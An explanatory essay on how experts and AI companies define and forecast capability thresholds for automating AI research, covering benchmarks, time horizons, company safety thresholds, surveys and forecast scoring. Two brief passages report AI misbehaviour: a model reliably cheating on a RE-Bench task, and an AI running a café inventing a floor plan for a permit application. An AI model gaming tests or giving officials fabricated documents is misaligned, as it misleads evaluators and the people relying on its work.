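# Resolving expert disagreement about the capability thresholds that trigger AI research automation

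## What does it mean for a capability threshold to trigger research automation?

AI research automation, often called "AI R&D automation", is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI. It attracts attention because it could create a feedback loop in which AI systems find better ways to make AI systems, the improved systems find more, and progress becomes faster than people alone could achieve. Some companies pursue it openly. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was working towards an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

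A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability, or of AI's effects, that people treat as a sign of research automation or as a cue to respond to it. The word "trigger" can refer to a cause or to a rule. A forecaster who expects some level of ability to trigger research automation is predicting that the ability will cause it. A company that writes a threshold into its safety policy is committing to tighten security or stop development once a model reaches that level, whether or not the predicted effects have appeared. Experts disagree about both the predictions and the rules, and they can do so even when they agree on how well a model did on a test. Some of this disagreement is about the future, but much of it comes from people using the same phrase for different things.

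### The work itself

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into stages. Researchers think up ideas and decide which to try first. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and gathering data. They run the experiments, which for a large training run involves spreading the job over many machines and watching for failures. Then they interpret the results, which gives them new ideas. AI can contribute to any of these stages and to any degree, from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI agents that carry out the whole cycle. The claim that "AI has automated AI research" is therefore too vague to be useful unless it specifies which stage and how much of it.

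AI systems made the most early progress in coding. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, split AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), they expected implementation to be easier to automate because examples of code are plentiful and a developer can quickly check whether a program works. It takes longer to check whether a research idea was worth a month of computing time. Selection could also be automated, though. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

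### Score, uplift, automation, acceleration

The statement that AI "can now do AI research" may mean any of four things. The first is that a model did well on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. The second is uplift, which is how much more work people get done with AI than without it. The third is full automation, which means that AI systems could do the whole job without people, at a cost a company would pay. The fourth is acceleration, which means that AI progress as a whole is some factor faster than an earlier baseline rate.

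An AI can score well on benchmarks and still provide little uplift. The benchmarks mostly test software engineering, as Chan and colleagues point out, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to workplaces where people must fit the AI's output into their other work. A given uplift, in turn, produces a smaller acceleration in AI progress. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) imagined AI agents that make many researchers 50% more productive. They guessed that algorithmic progress (getting more ability out of the same amount of computing) might be only 15% faster, because researchers also wait for computing power. Jurkovic assumed that algorithms accounted for half of all AI progress in 2024, in which case a 50% uplift would make AI progress as a whole about 7 or 8% faster.

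The speedup shrinks more at the top of the range. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that AI made research coding about 100 times faster, and estimated that algorithmic progress would then go about five times faster. Experiments still take time to run, and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding takes up half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. The figure of five is Kokotajlo and Lifland's best guess from a breakdown of separate speedups, and they say they don't know the true figure.

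Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the company that makes Claude, contains a worked example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power for training, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these produce ninefold growth in effective compute, the amount of computing that would have been needed to match a model's ability with older algorithms. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

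*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR, assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms. Under the standard economic formula for this case (a Cobb-Douglas function), output grows with the square root of labour if computing power stays fixed. Making algorithmic progress two to three times faster then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A doubling of progress and a tenfold labour uplift may therefore describe the same company in the same month. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. If labour counted for two thirds and computing for one third, tripling algorithmic progress would take an uplift of about five instead of nine. Cotra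 also warns that a tenfold uplift is closer to each researcher having ten working days for every calendar day than to each having ten colleagues.

Full automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. AI systems that replaced a company's whole research staff, in the same numbers and working at the same speed, would not change the pace of progress. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the fivefold speedup occurs while human scientists are still choosing the experiments.

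Companies also publish figures that fit none of the four claims. According to Fortune, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. This figure measures AI activity, and the researchers could have got four times as much done or only a tenth more, depending on how much useful work the agents did in each agent-workday.

### Three measures

RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research engineering tasks from METR, such as making a piece of machine-learning code run faster. On each task, the starting code scores 0, a human expert's reference solution scores 1, and better solutions score above 1. Lifland and Jurkovic give the median human scores as 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, so a competent professional usually falls short of the reference solution even with a full working day. They treat 1.5, which is higher than about 95% of human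 attempts, as the practical ceiling. They also drop two of the seven tasks, one because a model could do well by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, reliably cheated on it.

An AI with a top score on RE-Bench might still be unable to do a research engineer's job. The benchmark's tasks require little background knowledge and come with a scoring function, so the AI can always check its progress. An engineer at an AI company may have to change code spread over more than 500,000 lines, working from a vague description and without ready-made tests. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate the time needed to close each of these gaps separately, and they concede that most of those estimates rest on much less data than the benchmark trend.

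METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours. An AI that succeeds half the time at tasks of that length has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, though it may finish them in far less time.

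To get the number, METR times skilled people on each task and runs each model about eight times on it. It then fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. For an 80% chance, t must equal h divided by 4^(1/b), so with b = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Two people can quote figures that differ fourfold for the same model and both be right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

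The curve depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 to keep up with the models. That same month, in a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned against reading much into horizons of months or years. All the tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. Very high reliability is also hard to measure, because measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with errors in well under 1% of them.

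The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale by combining their results on many benchmarks. A statistical fit estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, so Epoch AI can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. A point on the index doesn't correspond to a number of hours or an amount of money. People mostly use the slope, the number of points that the best models gain per year. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, and the main public figure on that question is an approximate doubling of the slope on the company's internal version of the index.

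### Milestones and forecasts about them

Forecasters prefer named milestones to scores, but milestones with similar names can require different capabilities. The superhuman coder is the most exactly defined. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's version, a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The agents don't have to choose the experiments. A superhuman AI researcher must meet the same speed and number requirements while doing the best human researcher's whole job, including coming up with ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected algorithmic progress to be 5 times faster with the coder and 25 times faster with the researcher. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher or very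 close to one.

An automated coder is a less demanding threshold, met by an AI that could take over all of an AI project's coding, even if it is not 30 times faster than the people it replaces. Forecasters use "research parity" for the point at which AI systems working without people would make about as much research progress as people working without AI.

If one forecaster expects an automated coder in 2028 and another expects a superhuman coder in 2029, they may still agree, because the year's difference could come entirely from how the two terms are defined. Lifland and Jurkovic separately estimate the last gap, from human cost and speed to 30 times as many agents working 30 times as fast. Their median estimates were about seven and six months of progress at the 2024 pace, respectively, and professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch put the gap at 13.5 months.

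The multipliers cause a similar problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of five excludes growth in computing power. If algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally to progress, and only algorithmic progress speeds up fivefold, then overall progress is (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 times as fast. Two people could therefore give multipliers of five and three while describing the same speedup.

Forecasters can also agree on a date while disagreeing about the threshold. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic each put their own assumptions into a forecasting model based on time horizons, and each got 2027 as the median year for the arrival of a superhuman coder. But Lifland's central estimate of the time horizon this coder would need on METR's tasks was ten years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Both gave very wide ranges around these figures. Still, Jurkovic would have thought an AI with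 a two-month horizon was probably a superhuman coder, while Lifland would have thought it fell far short.

Many of these forecasts are conditional, meaning they give the probability of one event assuming that another happens. Assuming a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave July 2027 as the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, with an 80% chance that it arrives between March 2027 and March 2028. Lifland did not expect that assumption to hold, since his own all-things-considered median for the coder was 2030. If March 2027 passes with no superhuman coder, nobody can score the forecast as right or wrong.

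Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Judging calibration takes many settled questions, so a single milestone cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use, for instance by answering every question with the historical average.

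### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published thresholds for research automation. The current texts are the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers its laboratory Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Some thresholds describe what a model can do, and others describe how the work or the pace of progress has changed.

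| Threshold | Condition | Kind | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by substitution | Models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Ability | Its own staff |
| Anthropic, by acceleration | The company observes or expects double the rate of AI progress, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Effect | The expected rate, and the fastest extended rate so far, without significant AI contributions |
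| Google, automation level 1 | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Ability | Its own teams |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | Effect | Historical rates |
| OpenAI, High | The model's impact equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Effect (uplift) | Its researchers in 2024 |
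| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Ability | Human scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | A new model generation in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Effect | The pace of 2024 |

In February 2026, Anthropic defined its threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers found the language unclear, and in April Anthropic published a revised definition, which it said did not significantly change the substance. The July version, however, uses a different baseline from February's. Progress must be both double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and double the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. If progress between 2018 and 2024 was uneven, its fastest stretch exceeded the period's average, so the newer test is harder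 to meet.

The effect thresholds differ widely in size. A company whose progress had tripled because of AI would have passed Anthropic's threshold and probably Google's, which has no number, but would be well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. If a model reaches its Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google recommends tighter security for the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, with a stricter level for automation than for acceleration. Anthropic lists its plans, such as ambitious security projects and externally reviewed risk reports, and makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

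The main practical difference between the two kinds is timing. A company can judge an ability before anyone relies on it, at least in principle, while an effect shows up only after the AI has been at work for some time. OpenAI acknowledges this delay with the word "lagging", and Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" avoids it, since an expectation can be enough. Abilities are difficult to judge because nobody has a test for replacing a whole research staff. Google doesn't expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use information about its own acceleration alongside formal tests. That is sensible, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what the company chooses to disclose.

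An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the Critical threshold takes effect too late. At five times the normal speed, about three years' worth of progress would occur in the "several months" before the rule applies, and OpenAI defines neither "several months" nor a generational improvement. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would evolve the framework, so the wording may change.) The critique proposes halting when the 50% time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. Outsiders could at least check such a rule, but it would rely on a benchmark score instead of a measured effect on the pace of progress, and at the task lengths where METR considers its own measure hardest to interpret. Lifland and Jurkovic could both accept the score and still disagree about whether the model could do a research engineer's job.

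## How far apart are the experts, and on which step do they part?

A forecast that AI will automate AI research usually rests on two judgments: whether AI systems will reach some measured level of ability, and whether systems at that level could do the research. Let B be the event that AI reaches the benchmark level by a given date, and R the event that AI automates AI research by the same date. Then

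P(R) = P(B) P(R|B) + P(not B) P(R|not B)

where P(R|B) is the probability of R assuming that B happens.

Suppose two experts agree that R cannot happen without B, so the last term is zero. The first is nearly sure that AI will reach the benchmark level but doubts that research automation would follow, with P(B) at 0.9 and P(R|B) at 0.2. The second doubts that AI will reach the level but thinks automation would probably follow if it did, with P(B) at 0.3 and P(R|B) at 0.6. Both therefore give research automation a probability of 0.18, even though they disagree about both of the probabilities that produce it. If AI then reaches the level, the first expert's estimate rises only to 0.2, while the second's rises to 0.6.

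Two other experts might give 0.45 and 0.10 and look much further apart. If both put P(R|B) at 0.5 and they differ only on P(B), at 0.9 and 0.2, the same benchmark result brings them into full agreement.

The last term isn't always zero, because AI could automate research without ever scoring at the benchmark level. This could happen if the test measures the wrong skills or runs out of hard tasks. In July, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) noted in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models had reached the top of METR's measuring range. METR's test might therefore not show when models cross a much higher threshold, however capable they become.

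### The spread of opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has regularly surveyed experts on AI since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has 339 experts, of whom 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with records of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

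For many questions, each panellist gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, which lets the organisers separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. If an expert is picked at random and an outcome is then drawn from that expert's probability distribution, the variance of the outcome is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their central estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within each expert and 51% to disagreement between experts. These shares depend on assumptions about the shape of each distribution, since three percentiles don't determine it. If the shares are roughly right, about half the spread would remain even if the experts settled all their differences.

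Some of those differences are very large. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the US revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%. Agreement can also be misleading, as with the two experts at 0.18. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey wave in which panellists whose forecasts pointed the same way gave very different reasons for them. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without any growth in staff.

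Unclear definitions account for only part of the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt et al. (2026) observe that colleagues with similar training and the same data can still differ widely about timelines.

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for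 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The same panel put artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. The survey defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

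Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about the next benchmark result, but the median expert expected a twenty-year gap between AI completing a day-long software task and AGI. The AGI definition covers far more than AI research, so the panel might well expect research automation before 2050. Even so, many of these experts clearly don't think that an AI with a long time horizon on METR's tasks would also have the other capabilities AGI requires.

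People who spend much of their time forecasting AI research automation give earlier dates. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15%, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering). By full automation he means that dismissing every human researcher would slow a company's progress by only about 5%, which is a stricter test than research parity. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, also moved its dates earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and published another round of forecasts that summer with their colleague Brendan Halstead.

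| Forecaster | Time of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 | AI Futures Project |
| Brendan Halstead | Summer 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | AI Futures Project |
| Ajeya Cotra | By April 2026 | Research parity | Median early 2030 | Redwood Research |
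| Ryan Greenblatt | April 2026 | Research parity | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 | Redwood Research |
| Ryan Greenblatt | April 2026 | Full research automation | 26% by the end of 2028 | Redwood Research |
| Median LEAP expert | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Greenblatt and Cotra are only about a year apart on the same milestone. But these forecasters read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Kokotajlo says he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on one of his main inputs. The forecasts also assume different conditions, since Halstead's figures are for development that goes as fast as is technically feasible, while Greenblatt allows for ordinary regulation. Greenblatt also calls his own guesses unstable, and he had moved noticeably towards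 later dates in the week before he published.

Several of these forecasters place the main difficulty at P(R|B). In the summer update, the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, where the required level is clearer. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today and 20 for the automated coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. But if today's uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would take almost nine doublings, or about 44 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on today's uplift, which people also dispute.

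METR (2025) likewise found significant disagreement over what measurements of AI research ability imply, and commissioned a pilot survey of experts and superforecasters to find out where they differ.

### Company researchers and academics

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven participants came through their published work on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

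The experts agreed on a good deal. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, with each generation building a better one.

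The experts disagreed about what lies between good coding and automated research. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome. If B is strong coding ability, both groups expected B and differed over P(R|B). But the groups didn't divide neatly. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher objected to the idea of a sudden breakthrough, expecting the change to be gradual and observable.

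Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds, and 22 of the interviews contain an answer or a milestone to watch for. Coding ability came up eight times, often as a longer time horizon on METR's tasks. Five answers concerned demonstrations, such as an AI system training a 7-billion-parameter model almost unaided, even if it couldn't do it reliably. Other interviewees wanted to see a tenfold uplift for AI researchers. A PhD student set a harder test, that an AI come up with a new idea for training models and show that it works on a large model. Another researcher wanted AI to get better at judging research ideas in fields whose papers it hadn't trained on.

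These answers belong to different steps. A longer horizon is evidence about B, whereas a tenfold uplift is close to R itself. Someone waiting for the uplift could see the horizon double several times without changing their mind or being inconsistent. Even the plainest milestones leave room for argument (and one participant warned that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it tracks the real risk). One professor's milestone was 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. By the following spring, Greenblatt had AI systems doing what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on software projects, with bugs, missing features and low code quality. Whether that meets the professor's standard depends on how strictly one reads "entirely correct".

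The study is better evidence of how people reason than of how many hold each view. The sample wasn't random, and the ten participants from personal networks may have been unusually interested in the risks. Field devised the analysis categories alone, with no second coder to check them, and Claude sorted participants into the positions shown in the figures. The interviewers defined research-automating AI very broadly, as systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, so a participant who expected such systems might have been imagining a good assistant or a replacement for the whole staff.

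### Why the same evidence can support both camps

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half of closed discussion. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI. The other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works, and the report sets out four:

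- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement helps to remove the remaining obstacles. The gain in productivity goes from perhaps 20% to a factor of 10, then 100, then 1,000.
- **Fizzle.** AI again does a growing share, but the research yields too little improvement to keep the process going, and abilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates some kinds of work and not others, so the unautomated work sets the pace.
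- **Expanding pie.** AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Amdahl's law comes from computer science and has a simple form. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, and the tasks follow one another, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). Automating 90% of the work gives at most a tenfold speedup, and a hundredfold speedup requires automating 99%. The last few percentage points therefore have a large effect on the speedup, but we have the least evidence about them. In the expanding-pie picture, p might never get that high, because new human tasks keep being added to the total.

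A report that AI now does 90% of a company's research work would be compatible with all four pictures. According to Toner and colleagues, those who expect fast progress would say this automation will speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow progress would reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Failures are just as ambiguous. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side could attribute this to a lack of general intelligence and the other to a shortage of suitable software, which somebody would soon write.

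Experts can have good reason to keep disagreeing as evidence comes in. Evidence should change their views only to the extent that their theories predict different things, and progress can look much the same in an explosion and a fizzle until the fizzle levels off. If no major bottleneck has appeared, that may be because none exists or because progress hasn't reached one yet.

Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, generating ideas and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of benchmarks for the lower two levels but none for the upper two. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from one level to the next, because good data on the top level may not arrive until shortly before full automation. The advice is sensible, although someone who believes in the expanding pie would expect new levels to appear.

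### The substantive disagreements

Much of the argument concerns the difference between clean and messy work. A clean task has a precise goal and an easy way to check success. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct results, and the model can test its own work and correct its mistakes. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas as on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, he thinks the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about six working weeks on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the companies' internal tasks.

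Greenblatt thinks that not much current AI research is clean in this sense. The clean tasks include writing an efficient version of an experiment to an exact specification and building many internal tools. Most other research needs either expensive tests or good judgment, so he expects that excellent performance on clean tasks alone would give a moderate speedup before something else held the company back. He shortened his timelines anyway, partly because the models had surprised him and partly because an AI that reliably finds and fixes its own mistakes could in principle keep working on a task of any length.

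Wiblin gives the sceptics' evidence that AI does poorly on messy work. In a test that set AI models a month's work in fields such as product management, the best model in July 2026 completed everything required in only about 3% of tasks. An AI system managing a real café in Stockholm hired staff and dealt with officials, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ran the bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. These systems were still much better than their predecessors. Wiblin knows of no evaluation that shows whether the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work is closing, and this may be the most useful thing to measure.

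Experts also disagree about research judgment, often called "taste". Fifteen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the difficulty is validation, because AI can produce any number of ideas but someone has to find the few good ones. A PhD student argued that valuable ideas are rare exceptions, while models tend to learn what is typical. Greenblatt's experience in early 2026 supports this view. On an AI research problem that people had already optimised heavily, his system made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, and mostly tinkered instead of finding better approaches. He thought that AI with the research taste of the best human experts was at least several years away.

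New evidence soon cast doubt on that estimate. In the summer, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, and Lifland raised his own estimate of how fast taste improves. But the tasks had verifiable answers, and a sceptic will say the hardest judgments are the ones nobody can verify for months.

Computing power is another point of disagreement, raised as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews. A company that automated its entire research staff tomorrow would still have the same chips for running experiments, and Wiblin argues that the shortage of chips would hold it back even more than before. Greenblatt answers that much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, which very fast engineers with ordinary taste could speed up a lot. Better judgment would also get more out of each experiment. How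 much someone expects computing power to limit progress therefore depends partly on how good they expect AI's judgment to become, so experts who disagree about one tend to disagree about the other.

Research problems also get harder as people solve the easier ones. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some PhD work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but that this gain in productivity had only kept progress roughly constant. Wiblin adds that Anthropic's research team grew from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. Automation differs somewhat from both cases because an improved AI researcher might design its own successor, which better tools and more colleagues don't do. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to add research output faster than the remaining problems get harder, and nobody has yet observed whether this happens when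 AI does most of the research.

Each camp can also explain the other's views by its circumstances. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong, and that their managers encouraged discussion of self-improving AI. But people who already believe in it are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where people remember decades of failed promises. One said that raising the subject could get a person treated as a crackpot. These pressures, which favor belief in companies and skepticism in universities, may explain why people in each camp hold similar views, but they can't show which side is right.

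LEAP partly tests whether experts' forecasts follow their profession. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found statistically significant differences in only 32, or 7.8%. At the 5% threshold it used, chance alone would produce about 20. As groups, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave broadly similar forecasts, though members of each group disagreed widely. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the industry average could easily hide a difference between the leading AI companies and everyone else.

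## How can the dispute be turned into questions that events can settle?

Experts can disagree indefinitely about what a benchmark score means unless they find a future event that would count against one of their views. Forecasters write a question about such an event and later resolve the question by applying rules they fixed in advance to what happened. The question needs an observable event, a date, a source that will report the event, and a rule for unclear cases.

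*Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market question taken from the LEAP panel, has all four. The event is the percentage of US working hours in which people use generative AI, the date is 2027, and the source is a St. Louis Fed study. The fallback, in case the study ends, is for a panel of experts to pick a similar one.

The claim that AI will automate AI research by 2030 gives a date but doesn't define automation. In 2030, one forecaster could say the claim came true because AI writes all the code at some company, and another could disagree because people there still choose the experiments. Even a numerical claim, such as a threefold acceleration of AI progress, can't be tested until someone chooses a measure of progress and a baseline period and gets access to the data.

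### The cost of being concrete

An interviewee warned Field and colleagues that concrete thresholds track the real risk less closely. The warning was about limits that should set off a strong response from companies or governments, but it also applies to forecast questions this exact. Anyone can check a benchmark score, but it may have little to do with an intelligence explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement" is much closer to what people worry about, but two honest judges could disagree about whether it had happened.

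McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, give an example that shows how far a question can drift. One expert had named "AI systems helping to develop AI systems" as a warning sign, with AI-written review articles as an illustration. The question writers turned this into three conditions, and the question would resolve as "yes" if at least two of them held by 2026:

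- Journals in the top half by impact factor have published at least three review articles that AI wrote alone.
- At least three apps that AI wrote alone are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of the authors of highly cited mechanical engineering papers say they couldn't do their current research without AI.

None of these conditions involves developing AI, so all three could hold while AI research went on at its usual pace. AI could also take over half the work at an AI company while the question resolved as "no", because journals refused AI-written articles and mechanical engineers preferred their old methods.

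An imperfect proxy can still be useful, depending mostly on how often it gives a false alarm. Suppose an expert gives research automation a probability of 0.3 and thinks a proxy event has a 90% chance of occurring if automation happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. When the event occurs, the expert's probability should rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or about 0.56. If the chance of a false alarm were 10% instead of 30%, it would rise to about 0.79. McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers think through likely false positives and false negatives for each draft, and how much effort the question would take to forecast.

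Forecast questions can use looser proxies than red lines can, because nobody has to stop work when a question resolves as "yes". A company researcher warned Field and colleagues that AI might reach a threshold such as automated research and it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have held back progress for nothing. That is a reasonable objection to a red line, but seeing AI cross a threshold without consequences would be very useful to experts who disagree about what follows from it.

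### Scoring the answers

The Brier score is a standard way to score a probability once the question has resolved. It is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the forecast and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.14. If it happens, they score 0.25 and 0.74. If it doesn't, they score 0.25 and 0.02.

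Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p can expect an average score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated forecast, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because someone who believed the probability was 0.4 would get the best average score by saying 0.

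A single event can't show which of two forecasters is better. If the event had an even chance of happening, an expert who said 0.14 would still score better half the time than one who said 0.5, despite having made a much worse forecast. Over many such questions, the expert who always says 0.5 gets the better average score only if more than 32% of the events happen, since 0.32 is halfway between the two forecasts. Even if half happen, it takes about 31 independent questions before the expected difference between the two averages is twice its standard error. It's hard to find that many independent questions about AI milestones, because one better training method could settle a dozen of them in the same direction.

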